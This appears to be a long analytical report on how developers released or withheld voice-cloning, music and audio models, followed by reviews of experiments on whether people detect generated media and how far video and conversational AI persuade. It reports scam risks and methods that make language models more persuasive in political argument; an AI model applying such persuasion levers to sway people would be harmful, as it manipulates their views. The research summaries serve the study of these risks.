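OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (March 2024) presented a voice-cloning feature and said the company would not release it widely for the time being. It said that imitating people's voices carried serious risks, especially in an election year. A small group of partners had been testing the feature since late 2023. They had to get each speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and they could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored how the partners used it.

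OpenAI reported mostly benefits from the trial. In one case, doctors at the Lifespan health system restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, using a sample from a video she had recorded for a school project. The case is a strong argument for releasing the technology, but a scammer could use the same sort of video to clone someone's voice. OpenAI gave no figures for attempted misuse in the trial, and a few trusted partners were unlikely to attempt much.

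One reason for waiting was that other institutions needed time to adapt. OpenAI urged banks to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, and called for better ways to trace where recordings come from. This resembles the reasoning behind the head start that OpenAI later gave defenders with GPT-6 Astra, except that those defenders received the model and could use it to find their own weaknesses. A delay helps a bank only if the bank changes its procedures, which OpenAI could not make it do.

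OpenAI also proposed two safeguards for any company that widely releases voice cloning: a check that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go voice list" that blocks voices too similar to those of prominent figures. Under the harm account, OpenAI should care more about the consent check, and under the legal account, more about the list. The proposal fits either account, because OpenAI wanted both safeguards and the list would include politicians, whose faked voices could do harm before an election.

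In June 2024, OpenAI extended its caution to GPT-4o, limiting the general release to preset voices recorded by actors. The model could still imitate other voices, and OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4o system card that in rare cases during testing the model had unintentionally imitated the user's voice. OpenAI's detector caught every meaningful departure from the approved voice in internal tests.

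Preset voices can also cause disputes. In May 2024, OpenAI paused a voice called Sky after the actress Scarlett Johansson said it sounded very much like her. OpenAI said it had hired a different actress, who used her natural voice. A consent check would not have settled the dispute, since the actress who recorded the voice had consented.

### Where custom voices stand now

OpenAI now sells much of what it withheld in 2024, under the name custom voices. OpenAI's guide for developers describes two ways to make one. Any API customer can describe a voice in writing and have the model generate it, without a recording or consent. To copy a real voice, the customer must provide a short sample and a second recording in which the speaker gives consent. OpenAI's *Text to speech* guide adds that the speaker must read a set phrase, and that only eligible customers, approved through the sales team, can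 use the feature. OpenAI says it limits access "to ensure safe use".

The set phrase is a version of the check that OpenAI proposed in 2024. It stops someone from uploading a clip from YouTube, though a determined forger might produce the phrase with another company's voice cloner. Approval by the sales team is probably the stronger barrier, because it ties each voice to a named business under contract. The approval requirement also suits a company that wants large corporate customers.

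The examples in OpenAI's 2024 preview of Voice Engine included audio prepared in advance, such as translated videos. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* announced that developers could use a model that listens and speaks at the same time, with custom voices and support for telephone calls. An approved customer can now have a copied voice hold a live phone conversation.

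xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offers cloning with a different restriction. Customers of xAI can upload a sample and start using the voice immediately, but only in the United States, and not in Illinois. That state has a law under which people can sue companies that collect their voiceprints without written consent. Residents of Illinois are no easier to defraud than residents of Indiana, so legal exposure explains the exception much better than harm does.

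### Cloning that anyone can download

Unlike with VALL-E, Microsoft let anyone download VibeVoice-TTS, which it published on August 25, 2025. The model could produce up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers, in voices taken from sample recordings. A copy of its model card, *VibeVoice 1.5B*, shows that Microsoft had thought about impersonation. Microsoft forbade users to clone a real person's voice without recorded consent, pass off output as a genuine recording, or convert voices live on phone and video calls. The software added a spoken notice that AI had made the audio and an inaudible watermark, and Microsoft said it logged requests to look for abuse.

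These precautions suit a hosted service better than a download, since anyone able to edit the code could remove the spoken notice.

Eleven days after the release, Microsoft announced on its project page, *VibeVoice* (2025), that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and had removed the speech-generation code. A surviving copy of the documentation, *VibeVoice-TTS*, has the note "Disabled due to widespread misuse." Microsoft was responding to misuse it had observed, whereas Meta and OpenAI had only predicted misuse. But it did not say what people had done with VibeVoice, how many had misused it, or whether anyone had been harmed.

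In an earlier version of the notice, Microsoft (2025) said that the project would stay disabled until out-of-scope use was "no longer possible". No developer can meet that condition with a downloadable model, and the later notice omits it. Microsoft disabled the larger version but kept linking to the weights of the smaller one. Users had already saved the code, and one posted a converted copy of the larger model, *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, on Hugging Face. When Microsoft released another VibeVoice speech model that December, it supplied a selection of voices itself.

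Microsoft published in 2025 what it had kept private in 2023, possibly reasoning that one more cloning tool would add little risk when people could already download others. The misuse it found does not refute that argument, because the same people might have used another tool. But it suggests that Microsoft either underestimated the misuse or had not decided beforehand how much it would tolerate.

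Other developers have continued to publish speech models. Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3-TTS in January 2026 under a licence that permits commercial use, and reported that it could clone a voice from three seconds of audio. The French company Mistral released the weights for Voxtral TTS in March under a licence that forbids commercial use. A licence like Mistral's protects the company's sales more than the public, since its terms are unlikely to deter someone planning a fraud.

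Models could already copy a voice from two or three seconds of audio in 2023. Since then, access to these models has changed more than their ability to copy voices.

| Voice model | Sample needed | Who could clone a voice with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guided-TTS 2, 2022 | 10 seconds | Its developers |
| VALL-E, 2023 | 3 seconds | Its developers |
| Voicebox, 2023 | 2 seconds | Its developers |
| Voice Engine, previewed 2024 | 15 seconds | A few partners, with the speaker's consent |
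| VibeVoice-TTS, 2025 | A voice recording | Anyone; copies remain after the withdrawal |
| Qwen3-TTS, 2026 | 3 seconds | Anyone |
| OpenAI custom voices, 2026 | A short recording | Approved customers, with the speaker's consent |

### Dessa and voices that imitate nobody

Consent checks protect the person whose voice a model copies, but they do not help with a voice that sounds human and belongs to no one. In October 2026, the payments company Block presented Dessa, a speech model trained only on recordings of human conversation, without any text. According to Block's *Dessa* page, the model chooses its own voice and personality. It laughs mid-sentence, interrupts, and murmurs "yeah" while the other person is talking.

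The public can listen to recordings of Dessa, but Block offered early access only to a small group of AI safety researchers, whom it asked to find risks it had not anticipated. Block also gave safety as a reason for building the model, since most voice assistants lose the emotion in speech when they turn it into text and might not detect that a person is in serious pain.

Croucher (2026), in *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone*, saw a danger in the same realism. People used to know at once from a mechanical voice that they were hearing a machine, while a warm voice could reassure an elderly caller just as well when a scammer is using it. The risk is that such a voice could deceive people without impersonating anyone, as generic voices did in hoax calls to schools. Block's selected recordings cannot show how often listeners would mistake Dessa for a person. But the model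 runs on a powerful laptop, so a scammer could use it at home if Block ever published the weights.

### Music before MusicLM

OpenAI was much less cautious about music than about text. In April 2020, five months after it finished the staged release of GPT-2, it published the code and weights of Jukebox all at once. Jukebox generated songs, with rough singing, from a chosen artist, genre and lyrics. OpenAI had trained it on 1.2 million songs from the web, and its samples imitated well-known singers. OpenAI restricted the model to non-commercial use and said it was researching bias and intellectual property rights, but it did not delay the release over either issue.

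OpenAI's decision to release Jukebox was reasonable if the concern was harm. The model took about nine hours to make one minute of music, and the ten musicians who tried it did not find it immediately useful in their work. Legal risk explains the decision less well, since OpenAI gave away a model that was trained on other people's songs and could imitate named performers. Perhaps a lawsuit over a slow research tool seemed unlikely in 2020.

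Google's AudioLM, from 2022, used one method to produce both speech and music. It could continue a few seconds of speech in the same voice, or a few seconds of piano music. Google said it had no plans to release the system more broadly, Music Ally reported. The danger Google described concerned speech, since someone might use the model to impersonate a speaker or fool a voice-identification system. Google built a detector for AudioLM's speech and reported 98.6% accuracy. Music Ally, which covers the music business, was more interested in the copyright of the training music and whether musicians would receive royalties.

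### MusicLM and the test for copying

In January 2023, Andrea Agostinelli and colleagues described Google's music model in *MusicLM: Generating Music From Text*. They had trained it on 280,000 hours of music, and it could follow a description such as a calm violin melody over a distorted guitar riff. They acknowledged the risk of "potential misappropriation of creative content" and said they had no plans to release the model at that point. They also mentioned bias in the training music and the danger of appropriating music from cultures it represented poorly.

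Unlike most developers who feared fraud or fake news, the MusicLM team could test for the problem it named, because it had the training data. MusicLM first generates a sequence of coarse codes that capture features such as melody and rhythm, then fills in the detail of the sound. The researchers gave the model a summary of each of several clips from the training set, in some trials with up to ten seconds of the clip's opening. They then compared the codes it generated for the next five seconds with the codes of the real continuation.

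"MusicLM: Generating Music From Text" counted an exact match only if every code in the five seconds of generated music was the same as in the training song. Fewer than 0.2% of the clips met that standard, even when the model was given a ten-second opening. Because different codes can sound alike, the paper also counted approximate matches, based on how close the overall mix of codes in one passage was to the mix in the other. About 1% of the clips had an approximate match, so press reports that MusicLM copied 1% of its output directly from its training songs overstated the result.

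Most users would type a description rather than supply the first ten seconds of a song, so ordinary use might produce fewer copies than the test did. But the researchers compared each output only with the clip used to prompt it, so they would have missed any tune MusicLM reproduced from a different song. Some of the closest approximate matches were also repetitive passages with little variety in their codes, which a songwriter might have trouble claiming as original.

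Whether 1% is low depends on the number of users. That rate would be a small problem in a laboratory, but a service that made a million tracks would produce 10,000 that resembled existing recordings. The test shows that Google took copying seriously, but not that the result determined its decision, because Google did not say what rate it would have accepted.

"Misappropriation" can mean a wrong to musicians or a reason for them to sue, so it is unclear from Google's wording which concerned it more. Both concerns differ from the reason developers usually gave for withholding speech models. A copied melody can harm its composer even if every listener knows a machine produced it, whereas a cloned voice does harm mostly when someone believes it is real.

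### Training on music with permission

Other developers dealt with ownership by choosing their training music more carefully. Harmonai, a group backed by Stability AI, released a test version of Dance Diffusion in 2022. Music Ally quoted Stability AI as saying that the official models used only public-domain recordings, music under Creative Commons licences (which let others reuse a work on stated terms), and contributions from artists who had chosen to take part. Harmonai explained that models of this type tend to memorize, so releasing one trained on copyrighted music could lead to legal trouble. Stability AI had released its image model, Stable Diffusion, that August without asking the owners of the training images.

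Permission to use its training music also made an open release easier for Meta. In June 2023 it published MusicGen, a downloadable model that turns descriptions into short pieces of music. Jade Copet and colleagues wrote in *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* that legal agreements with the rights holders covered all 20,000 hours of training music. Meta also removed the vocals from that music, so MusicGen could not sing convincingly. These two steps avoided the problem of imitating singers and most of the problem of copying songs.

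The MusicGen team also warned that generative models might compete unfairly with artists, which it called an open problem. It argued that open research would at least give everyone equal access to the tools. Equal access may help a musician who wants to use the model, but it does little for one whose clients use it instead of hiring them. Licensing training data can provide payment to the people whose recordings a developer uses, but it doesn't protect anyone else's income.

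Meta withheld its speech model, Voicebox, in the same month that it published its music model, MusicGen. It had similar research aims for both, but judged that only the speech model was too easy to misuse. The release of MusicGen fits both the harm and copyright explanations, since Meta had licensed the music. Its decision to withhold Voicebox is better evidence for the harm explanation. Meta had trained Voicebox on public-domain audiobooks, so it had little to fear from copyright owners, but it had plenty of reason to worry about impersonation.

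### How Google opened its music models

Google's reluctance to release MusicLM lasted less than four months. In May 2023, after working with musicians on how to use the model, it let people join a waiting list to try it in an experimental app. The app refused some requests that named an artist or asked for vocals. These limits addressed the most recognizable forms of imitation, but an instrumental track could still copy someone's melody.

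That November, Google DeepMind introduced a stronger model, Lyria. In an early YouTube trial, a small group of creators could make short soundtracks with the artificial voices of nine singers who had agreed to take part. Google marked the output with an inaudible watermark. A singer can object to an imitated voice even when the song is new, so Google applied the safeguard used for cloned speech, the speaker's consent, to a music product.

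In February 2026, Google added Lyria 3 to its Gemini app, where users could make 30-second tracks with lyrics and singing. By then Google was competing with start-ups such as Suno and Udio. Google said it had designed Lyria 3 for original expression, not for mimicking artists. If a user named a performer, the app treated the name as a loose guide to style or mood, and filters compared the output with existing music. The permitted uses had grown a great deal since 2023, but the safeguards still mainly addressed ownership.

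Google also published the weights of a music model, Magenta RealTime, for download in June 2025. It had trained the model mostly on instrumental stock music. The fears Google expressed about MusicLM evidently did not apply to every music model. The source of the training music and the presence of singing seem to have mattered as much as the modality.

### Sound effects

Developers have said very little about the dangers of generating other sounds, such as rain, traffic or a barking dog. Barnett found only four papers on generating such sounds, and none discussed a negative effect. Another paper, on generating audio from text, mentioned false information and lost jobs, but Barnett counted it under speech and music.

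Even with models for sound effects, Meta's and Stability AI's main precaution concerned ownership of the training data. When Meta published AudioGen in August 2023, it stressed that the model was trained on public sound effects. In 2024, Stability AI released Stable Audio Open, a downloadable model for effects and short musical samples. The company trained it on openly licensed recordings that it had screened for copyrighted music.

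The silence may be reasonable. Film studios have long had large libraries of recorded effects, so a model that generates similar sounds adds little risk. Some sounds can still help deceive people. Gunfire in the background would make a hoax emergency call more convincing, and the sound of an explosion could do the same for a fabricated video. But a caller can already play a recording of gunfire, and neither Meta nor Stability AI published a test of how much generated gunfire would add.

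## Experiments on whether people can tell generated content from real

Developers who held back speech models mostly feared that listeners would mistake a generated voice for a real one, but few of them measured how often listeners did. Psychologists and computer scientists have run many experiments on whether people can tell generated content from real, using text, pictures, video and music as well as voices. If people could reliably spot fakes in one modality but not in another, developers would have a reason to be more cautious about the second.

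### How a detection experiment works

Researchers usually mix genuine items with generated ones and ask participants to label each item as real or fake. When half the items are fake, someone who guesses will get about 50% right, which is called *chance performance*. Accuracy, the share of labels that are right, does not show whether a person mistakes fake items for real ones or real items for fake ones.

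Suppose Ana and Ben each listen to 100 recordings, 50 genuine and 50 cloned, and both classify 65% of them correctly. Ana trusts most of what she hears, so she accepts 45 of the genuine recordings but catches only 20 of the clones. Ben is more suspicious, so he accepts only 33 of the genuine recordings but catches 32 of the clones.

If only one recording in ten is a clone and Ana and Ben judge as before, Ana's accuracy rises to 85%, because she is good at accepting genuine recordings, while Ben's stays at about 66%. Yet Ben still catches 64% of the clones and Ana only 40%. Ben would be harder to defraud, but he would also hang up on a third of his genuine callers.

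Psychologists therefore calculate two further numbers. *Sensitivity*, written d′, measures how well someone tells the two kinds of item apart. *Response bias*, written c, measures which answer they lean towards. If a hit is a clone that the listener catches, and a false alarm is a genuine recording that the listener calls fake, then:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

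Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0. Someone who cannot hear any difference has a d′ of 0. Ana's rates of 40% and 10% give a d′ of 1.03, and Ben's rates of 64% and 34% give 0.77, so Ana is slightly better at hearing the difference despite their equal accuracy. She also leans strongly towards answering "real" (c = 0.77), while Ben is almost neutral (c = 0.03).

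Like Ana, most real participants tend to call items real. Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *As Good as a Coin Toss*, showed 1,276 people a mix of images, video and audio in online surveys designed to resemble a social media feed. Overall accuracy was 51.2%. Participants were right about 64.6% of the authentic items but only 38.8% of those with synthetic content. They missed some of the fakes because they called most items real, so a low score on fakes does not prove that the fakes were flawless.

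*A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (Frank, 2023) reported on 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China. Most were guessing, and they tended to rate generated audio, images and text as human-made.

### Why the pooled results do not rank the modalities

*As good as chance*, a meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, combines the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. The table gives participants' pooled accuracy for each modality, with the confidence interval, which is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

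| Modality | Pooled accuracy | Confidence interval | Number of results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audio | 62.08% | 38.23% to 83.18% | 8 |
| Video | 57.31% | 47.80% to 66.57% | 26 |
| Image | 53.16% | 42.12% to 64.64% | 18 |
| Text | 52.00% | 37.42% to 65.88% | 15 |
| All | 55.54% | 48.87% to 62.10% | 67 |

The intervals are far too wide to rank the modalities, although fake audio looks easiest to catch and fake text hardest. The interval for audio includes the central estimate for every other modality. Two intervals can overlap slightly even when there is a real difference, so it is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself. The estimated gap between audio and text is 10 points, but if these are the usual 95% intervals, fake audio could be anywhere from about 37 points easier to catch than fake text to 17 points harder.

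Diel and colleagues concluded that people perform at chance in all four modalities, because every interval includes 50%. But the audio results are also compatible with 80% accuracy. A small ability does appear when more studies of one narrow task are combined. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) combined 36 studies of still images of faces and found 56.1% accuracy, which was above chance, though results varied greatly between studies.

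Some reviewers think that such different studies should not be pooled. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) reviewed 40 studies but did not pool them because their designs and measures differed too much. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and, instead of pooling them, counted how many results were clearly above chance: all three for voice, three of seven for images and two of 24 for text.

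That count seems to put text last again, but some text studies had very few human judges, and Ramos based each interval on the number of judges. In one study, two poetry critics both identified the generated poem. A perfect score from two people gives an interval that starts at about 34%, so this result did not count as above chance. The larger text studies had conflicting results. In one, 600 online workers could not tell generated text from human writing, while in another, 576 readers of Hungarian stories were right 66% of the time.

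Accuracy can also vary more within a modality than between modalities. In the surveys by Cooke and colleagues, average accuracy ranged from 49.4% for images to 54.5% for video with sound, a gap of about five points. Among images, participants scored 46.6% on human faces and 54.7% on landscapes, a gap of about eight points.

### The same speech as text, sound and video

Presenting the same material in several forms is more informative. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports five preregistered experiments with 2,215 participants, several of which used this design. In the first experiment, 501 participants judged 32 speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, half of them fabricated. They were 57% accurate with a transcript, 64% with silent video, 81% with audio alone and 86% with video and sound.

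These participants caught more fabrications when they could see and hear the speaker, contrary to the common claim that people believe whatever they see on video. A fabricated video gives viewers more to check, such as lip movements and the rhythm of the voice, while readers of a transcript can only judge whether the politician would say such a thing. Judging that is different from judging whether a machine wrote the words, so the 57% does not measure how well people detect generated text.

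The fakes in the first experiment used voice actors. In a second experiment, Groh and colleagues compared actors with synthetic speech modelled on the presidents' voices. Participants caught 83% of the deepfakes with actors and 72% of those with synthetic speech. In a third experiment, where all the fakes used synthetic speech, participants were about 6 percentage points more accurate with audio alone than with a transcript, compared with 24 points in the first. The third experiment also gave participants no feedback, so synthetic speech may not explain the whole difference, but the advantage of hearing a speaker probably shrinks as voice cloning improves.

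Sound also helped in the surveys by Cooke and colleagues, though much less. Participants were 55.9% accurate on 30 videos with sound and 50.7% accurate on the same videos without it. Familiarity may partly explain the difference between the two studies, because almost any American knows how Biden and Trump talk.

Clips that are only partly fake may be particularly hard to detect. Cooke and colleagues found that participants correctly judged 49% of clips with synthetic video and sound, but only 43.4% of clips with synthetic video and authentic sound. The experiment did not test real video with synthetic speech, the combination at issue in Google's decision to leave speech editing out of Gemini Omni.

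### Cloned voices and generated faces

A scammer who imitates a relative needs the listener to recognize that relative's voice. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested whether people mistake a cloned voice for the person it copies, separately from whether it sounds human, in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service from ElevenLabs, then played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether both clips came from the same person. The listeners did not know that any of the voices were artificial.

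The typical listener answered "same" for 83% of the pairs in which one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for two different people with similar voices, so listeners were not simply answering "same" every time.

Barrington and colleagues asked another 300 people whether single clips were real or generated. The listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, and did better with longer clips. So people have some chance of noticing a fake when they are listening for one, but when they aren't, a clone usually passes as the person it copies.

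This is good experimental support for OpenAI's decision to offer only preset voices, since a preset voice does not imitate someone the listener knows. An important limitation is that the listeners compared short clips of strangers. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), another study of unfamiliar voices, notes that people remember the voice of a partner or close friend much better, so a clone of the same quality might not convince them. A bad phone line and a frightening story would make a clone more convincing.

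Skill at detecting one kind of fake may not carry over to another. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) tested the same 172 young adults on faces from Adobe Firefly, an image generator, and on ElevenLabs voice clones. Participants were 65.5% accurate on faces and 54.0% on voices, with average sensitivity of 0.85 and 0.20 respectively.

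A participant's sensitivity to fake faces explained only about 2% of the variation in sensitivity to fake voices. The link was just short of statistical significance. A larger study might confirm it, but a link this weak would be of little practical use. An employer could not assume that staff who are good at spotting fake profile pictures will also notice a cloned voice on the phone. The staff might not know their own limits either, since participants' confidence gave some indication of whether they were right about a face but no useful indication for voices.

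Participants in the study by Ivory and colleagues were better with faces than with voices, while those in the surveys by Cooke and colleagues were better with audio than with images. Each result depends on which generators the researchers chose and which examples they kept, so neither shows which modality deceives people more in general.

Training might help people detect generated content, but brief practice has not worked reliably for voices. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), listeners' brains responded differently to real and generated speech after short training, but the listeners still could not tell the two apart. Diel and colleagues found more encouraging evidence across 15 results from attempts to improve detection, including feedback, help from AI and exaggerating a deepfake's flaws. Pooled accuracy was 65%, with the clearest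 benefit for video.

### Music

The best-known figure on generated music is that 97% of people cannot tell it from human-made music. It comes from a survey of 9,000 adults in eight countries, which the polling company Ipsos conducted for the French streaming service Deezer (2025). Participants heard two generated tracks and one human-made track and had to say which were fully generated.

The scoring made this test much harder than the headline suggests. O'Brien explained in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* that anyone who got even one of the three tracks wrong failed. Someone who tossed a coin for each track would fail 87.5% of the time, so the fair comparison for the 97% failure rate is 87.5%, not 50%.

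Participants still did worse than chance. This suggests that these tracks misled many of them in the same way, for example if nearly everyone mistook one of the generated songs for a human one. All three clips were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). Three rock clips cannot represent music in general, however many people hear them. Deezer also promotes its own software for detecting generated music, so it has an interest in showing that listeners need help.

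Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) ran a more careful test in *Echoes of Humanity*. They took songs that users of Suno, a music generator, had posted online, and paired each with a human song from a collection that predates such services. They kept the answers of 308 listeners, who each heard two random pairs and two pairs of songs that a computer had measured as very similar.

When listeners picked one song in a pair as the generated one, they were right 53% of the time for random pairs, which is no better than chance, 66% for similar pairs, and 75% for similar pairs with lyrics. Similar pairs are probably easier because listeners don't have to separate signs of generation from differences in style. Listeners often mentioned the vocals in their comments. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better.

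These percentages exclude the 43% of answers in which the listener said that both songs were generated, that neither was, or that they could not tell. With those answers included, listeners identified the generated song only about a third of the time. Outside an experiment, people rarely hear a generated song next to a closely matched human one, so the result for random pairs probably better reflects ordinary listening.

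### People compared with automated detectors

Software can make up for people's weakness at spotting generated content in some modalities, but not yet in all. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people with automated detectors on the same kinds of material. On still faces, the better of two detectors was 97% accurate and people were 49% accurate. On videos, the better detector was 49% accurate and people were 63% accurate.

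The contrast is partly due to how well each detector suited the fakes. The face experiment used detectors known to find the traces that this type of image generator leaves. The video detectors had not been trained on the collection of videos in the test, and the better one labelled 86% of the genuine videos as fake. If a website relied on it, most of the videos it flagged would be genuine.

Phone footage makes automated detection of video harder still. In *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) compared 200 people with 95 detectors. On videos from YouTube, people averaged 74% and detectors 61%. On videos that volunteers recorded at home, often with poor lighting and partly hidden faces, people averaged 78% and detectors 54%.

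The average detector is less accurate than a well-chosen system would be. When Postiglione and colleagues combined the detectors' verdicts, accuracy rose to 87% on the YouTube videos, but only to 61% on the home recordings. Combining people's verdicts gave 89% and 93%, respectively. People mostly erred by accepting fakes, while detectors mostly erred by rejecting genuine videos, so a system that used both made no highly confident mistakes on either set. Such a system suits a court or newsroom with time to consult several reviewers, but it would be of little use to someone deciding whether to forward a clip.

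For text, the recent evidence favours neither people nor automated detectors. Ramos includes one study that compared them, in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of generated German academic texts and 64% of human-written ones. The detectors were also only slightly better than chance.

| Material | People | Automated detectors | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Still faces | 49% | 97%, better of two | Pehlivanoglu and colleagues |
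| Video, research collection | 63% | 49%, better of two | Pehlivanoglu and colleagues |
| Video, from YouTube | 74% | 61%, average of 95 | Postiglione and colleagues |
| Video, recorded at home | 78% | 54%, average of 95 | Postiglione and colleagues |
| German academic text, generated items only | 57% | Slightly above chance | Ramos |

Much of the evidence for speech and music comes from companies describing their own tools. Google tested its detector on speech from AudioLM, but a scammer could use another model. Deezer says it can detect fully generated songs from Suno, Udio and similar services, though it gave no error rates when it published its survey. A streaming service can check a song before anyone hears it, but Barrington and colleagues note that most audio detectors do not work during a live call.

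Existing detectors are difficult to compare fairly because they process their data and measure success in incompatible ways. *DetectZoo* (2026) should make independent comparison easier by running 61 detectors for text, audio and images through the same tests.

### From the laboratory to everyday life

Detection studies quickly become outdated. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues used fake faces from StyleGAN2, an image generator several years older than their paper. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) used much newer material. They tested 973 American adults in November 2025 on everyday scenes from Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and Midjourney, but OpenAI had discontinued Sora by the time their results appeared a year later.

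These participants were 62.5% accurate, with a sensitivity of 0.66 and almost no bias towards either answer. Participants in the earlier surveys by Cooke and colleagues scored 50.7% on silent video. Comparing the two results can't show whether generated video has become easier to spot, because the teams used different clips, and Xue and colleagues chose theirs partly by how difficult they had proved in a pilot test. Xue and colleagues also removed the sound, which Sora 2 and Veo 3 can both generate, so their result does not show how convincing the videos would be with it.

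Another problem is that most experimenters warn people to expect fakes. In a small study included by Ramos, participants held a text conversation with either a person or a chatbot. Those who knew that their partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not know.

In their last experiment, Groh and colleagues asked 200 people what came to mind after each political speech, without warning them that some were fabricated. Participants expressed suspicion about 32.4% of the fabricated videos with sound and 6% of the real ones. For sound alone, they suspected 13% of the fabricated speeches and 8.6% of the real ones, and for transcripts, 7.3% and 4.8%. People who had been about 80% accurate with audio when they knew to look for fakes might therefore rarely notice a fake voicemail. The result gives some reason for caution about speech, but just as much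 about invented quotations, which anyone can type without a model.

In everyday life, people also have clues that experimenters remove. Someone who gets a strange call, apparently from a relative, can call the relative back, and a reader can check whether any newspaper has reported a politician's remark. But people check only if they have doubts, and many are overconfident. On average, participants in the study by Xue and colleagues overestimated their skill relative to other people's by almost 13 percentile points. Those who were too certain of their individual judgments were also more willing to share the videos.

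Even if these experiments measured detection perfectly, they would not measure harm. Someone who mistakes a generated cat video for a real one has usually lost nothing, and knowing whether people can spot a political fake does not tell us whether it changes their beliefs. Victims of fake nudes suffer even when nobody is fooled.

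## Experiments on whether generated content persuades or deceives

Researchers measure separately whether people believe that an event happened and whether they change their minds about an issue, since content can do one without the other. Someone can be fooled by a fake video of a senator praising a new tax and still oppose the tax, or suspect that the video is fake and still find its argument convincing. If speech or video deceived or persuaded people much more than text does, developers would have a reason to release that modality more cautiously.

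### The same message watched and read

*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) is one of the most careful comparisons of video and text, though none of its footage was AI-generated. Its two experiments, with 7,609 Americans, used 48 political advertisements and 24 popular YouTube videos about COVID-19. For each message, participants were randomly assigned to watch the clip, read a transcript that also described the visuals, or receive nothing.

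Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the message. Those who had watched or read it also rated whether the event had really happened, for example whether Senator Bernie Sanders had called for free public college. The table gives video's advantage over the transcript in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary.

| Outcome | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
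| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that the event happened | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Willingness to share it | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Interest in learning more | 0.01 | 0.01 |

An advantage of 0.27 means the average viewer was surer of the event than about 61% of readers. An advantage of 0.1 is close to nothing, since it puts the average viewer ahead of only 54% of readers. Every clip had a larger effect on belief than any clip had on agreement.

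Reading the transcript changed people's agreement by only 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations compared with receiving nothing, so neither form persuaded people much. As Wittenberg and colleagues point out, the comparison probably overstates video's advantage, because a campaign trying to persuade readers would write an article, not send a transcript.

The belief result is harder to apply to AI because the clips were real, so the people who believed them were right. To test whether video is better at deceiving people, researchers have to show people something that never happened.

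### Fabricated scandals

Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, tested deepfakes that they made with a professional actor and industry partners. They found that the deepfakes were about as credible as the same kind of false information in text or audio. More than 40% of a representative American sample believed in a scandal that had never occurred, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The videos also made people think worse of the politician, but so did other fake news and ordinary attack ads.

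Two in five people is a worrying share, but the result suggests that someone who wants to spread a false scandal gains little by making a video instead of writing a headline.

Video may have helped people believe real events but not fabricated ones because viewers noticed flaws in the deepfakes, which cancelled out the advantage of seeing the event. If so, the advantage may return as the flaws disappear. Barari and colleagues had circulated a version of their paper by 2021, so their deepfakes are much older than anything from Sora 2 or Veo 3. A flawless deepfake would look just like real footage, so a reasonable guess is that it would have the same advantage over text that Wittenberg and colleagues measured for real footage, about 0.27 standard deviations. That would be useful to a propagandist, but it is far from making people believe whatever they see.

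Deepfakes can also leave people unsure instead of fooled. In Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*, researchers describe their experiment with a video in which a fake Barack Obama insults Donald Trump. Some participants watched edited versions, while others saw the full video, which reveals the trick. Those who saw the edited versions were no more likely to believe that Obama had said the words, but much more likely to be uncertain. A test that counts only false beliefs would miss this effect, which may matter more for public trust than for any single lie.

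### What makes a written conversation persuasive

Being able to reply to a speaker seems to matter more for changing people's minds than being able to see or hear one. The main evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging written messages with one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position. The experiments covered 707 issues and included a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

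Some participants read a single 200-word message written by AI instead of having a conversation with the same model. The message moved opinions by about 7 percentage points, and the conversation moved them by about 10. Both were text, so the difference of around 3 points comes entirely from interaction.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what makes a model more persuasive.

| Change | Added effect, in percentage points |
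| --- | --- |
| Conversation instead of one written message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction | 2.3 |
| Picking each reply with a second model that predicts persuasion, for open-weight models | 2.3 |
| The same method, for commercial models | 0.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
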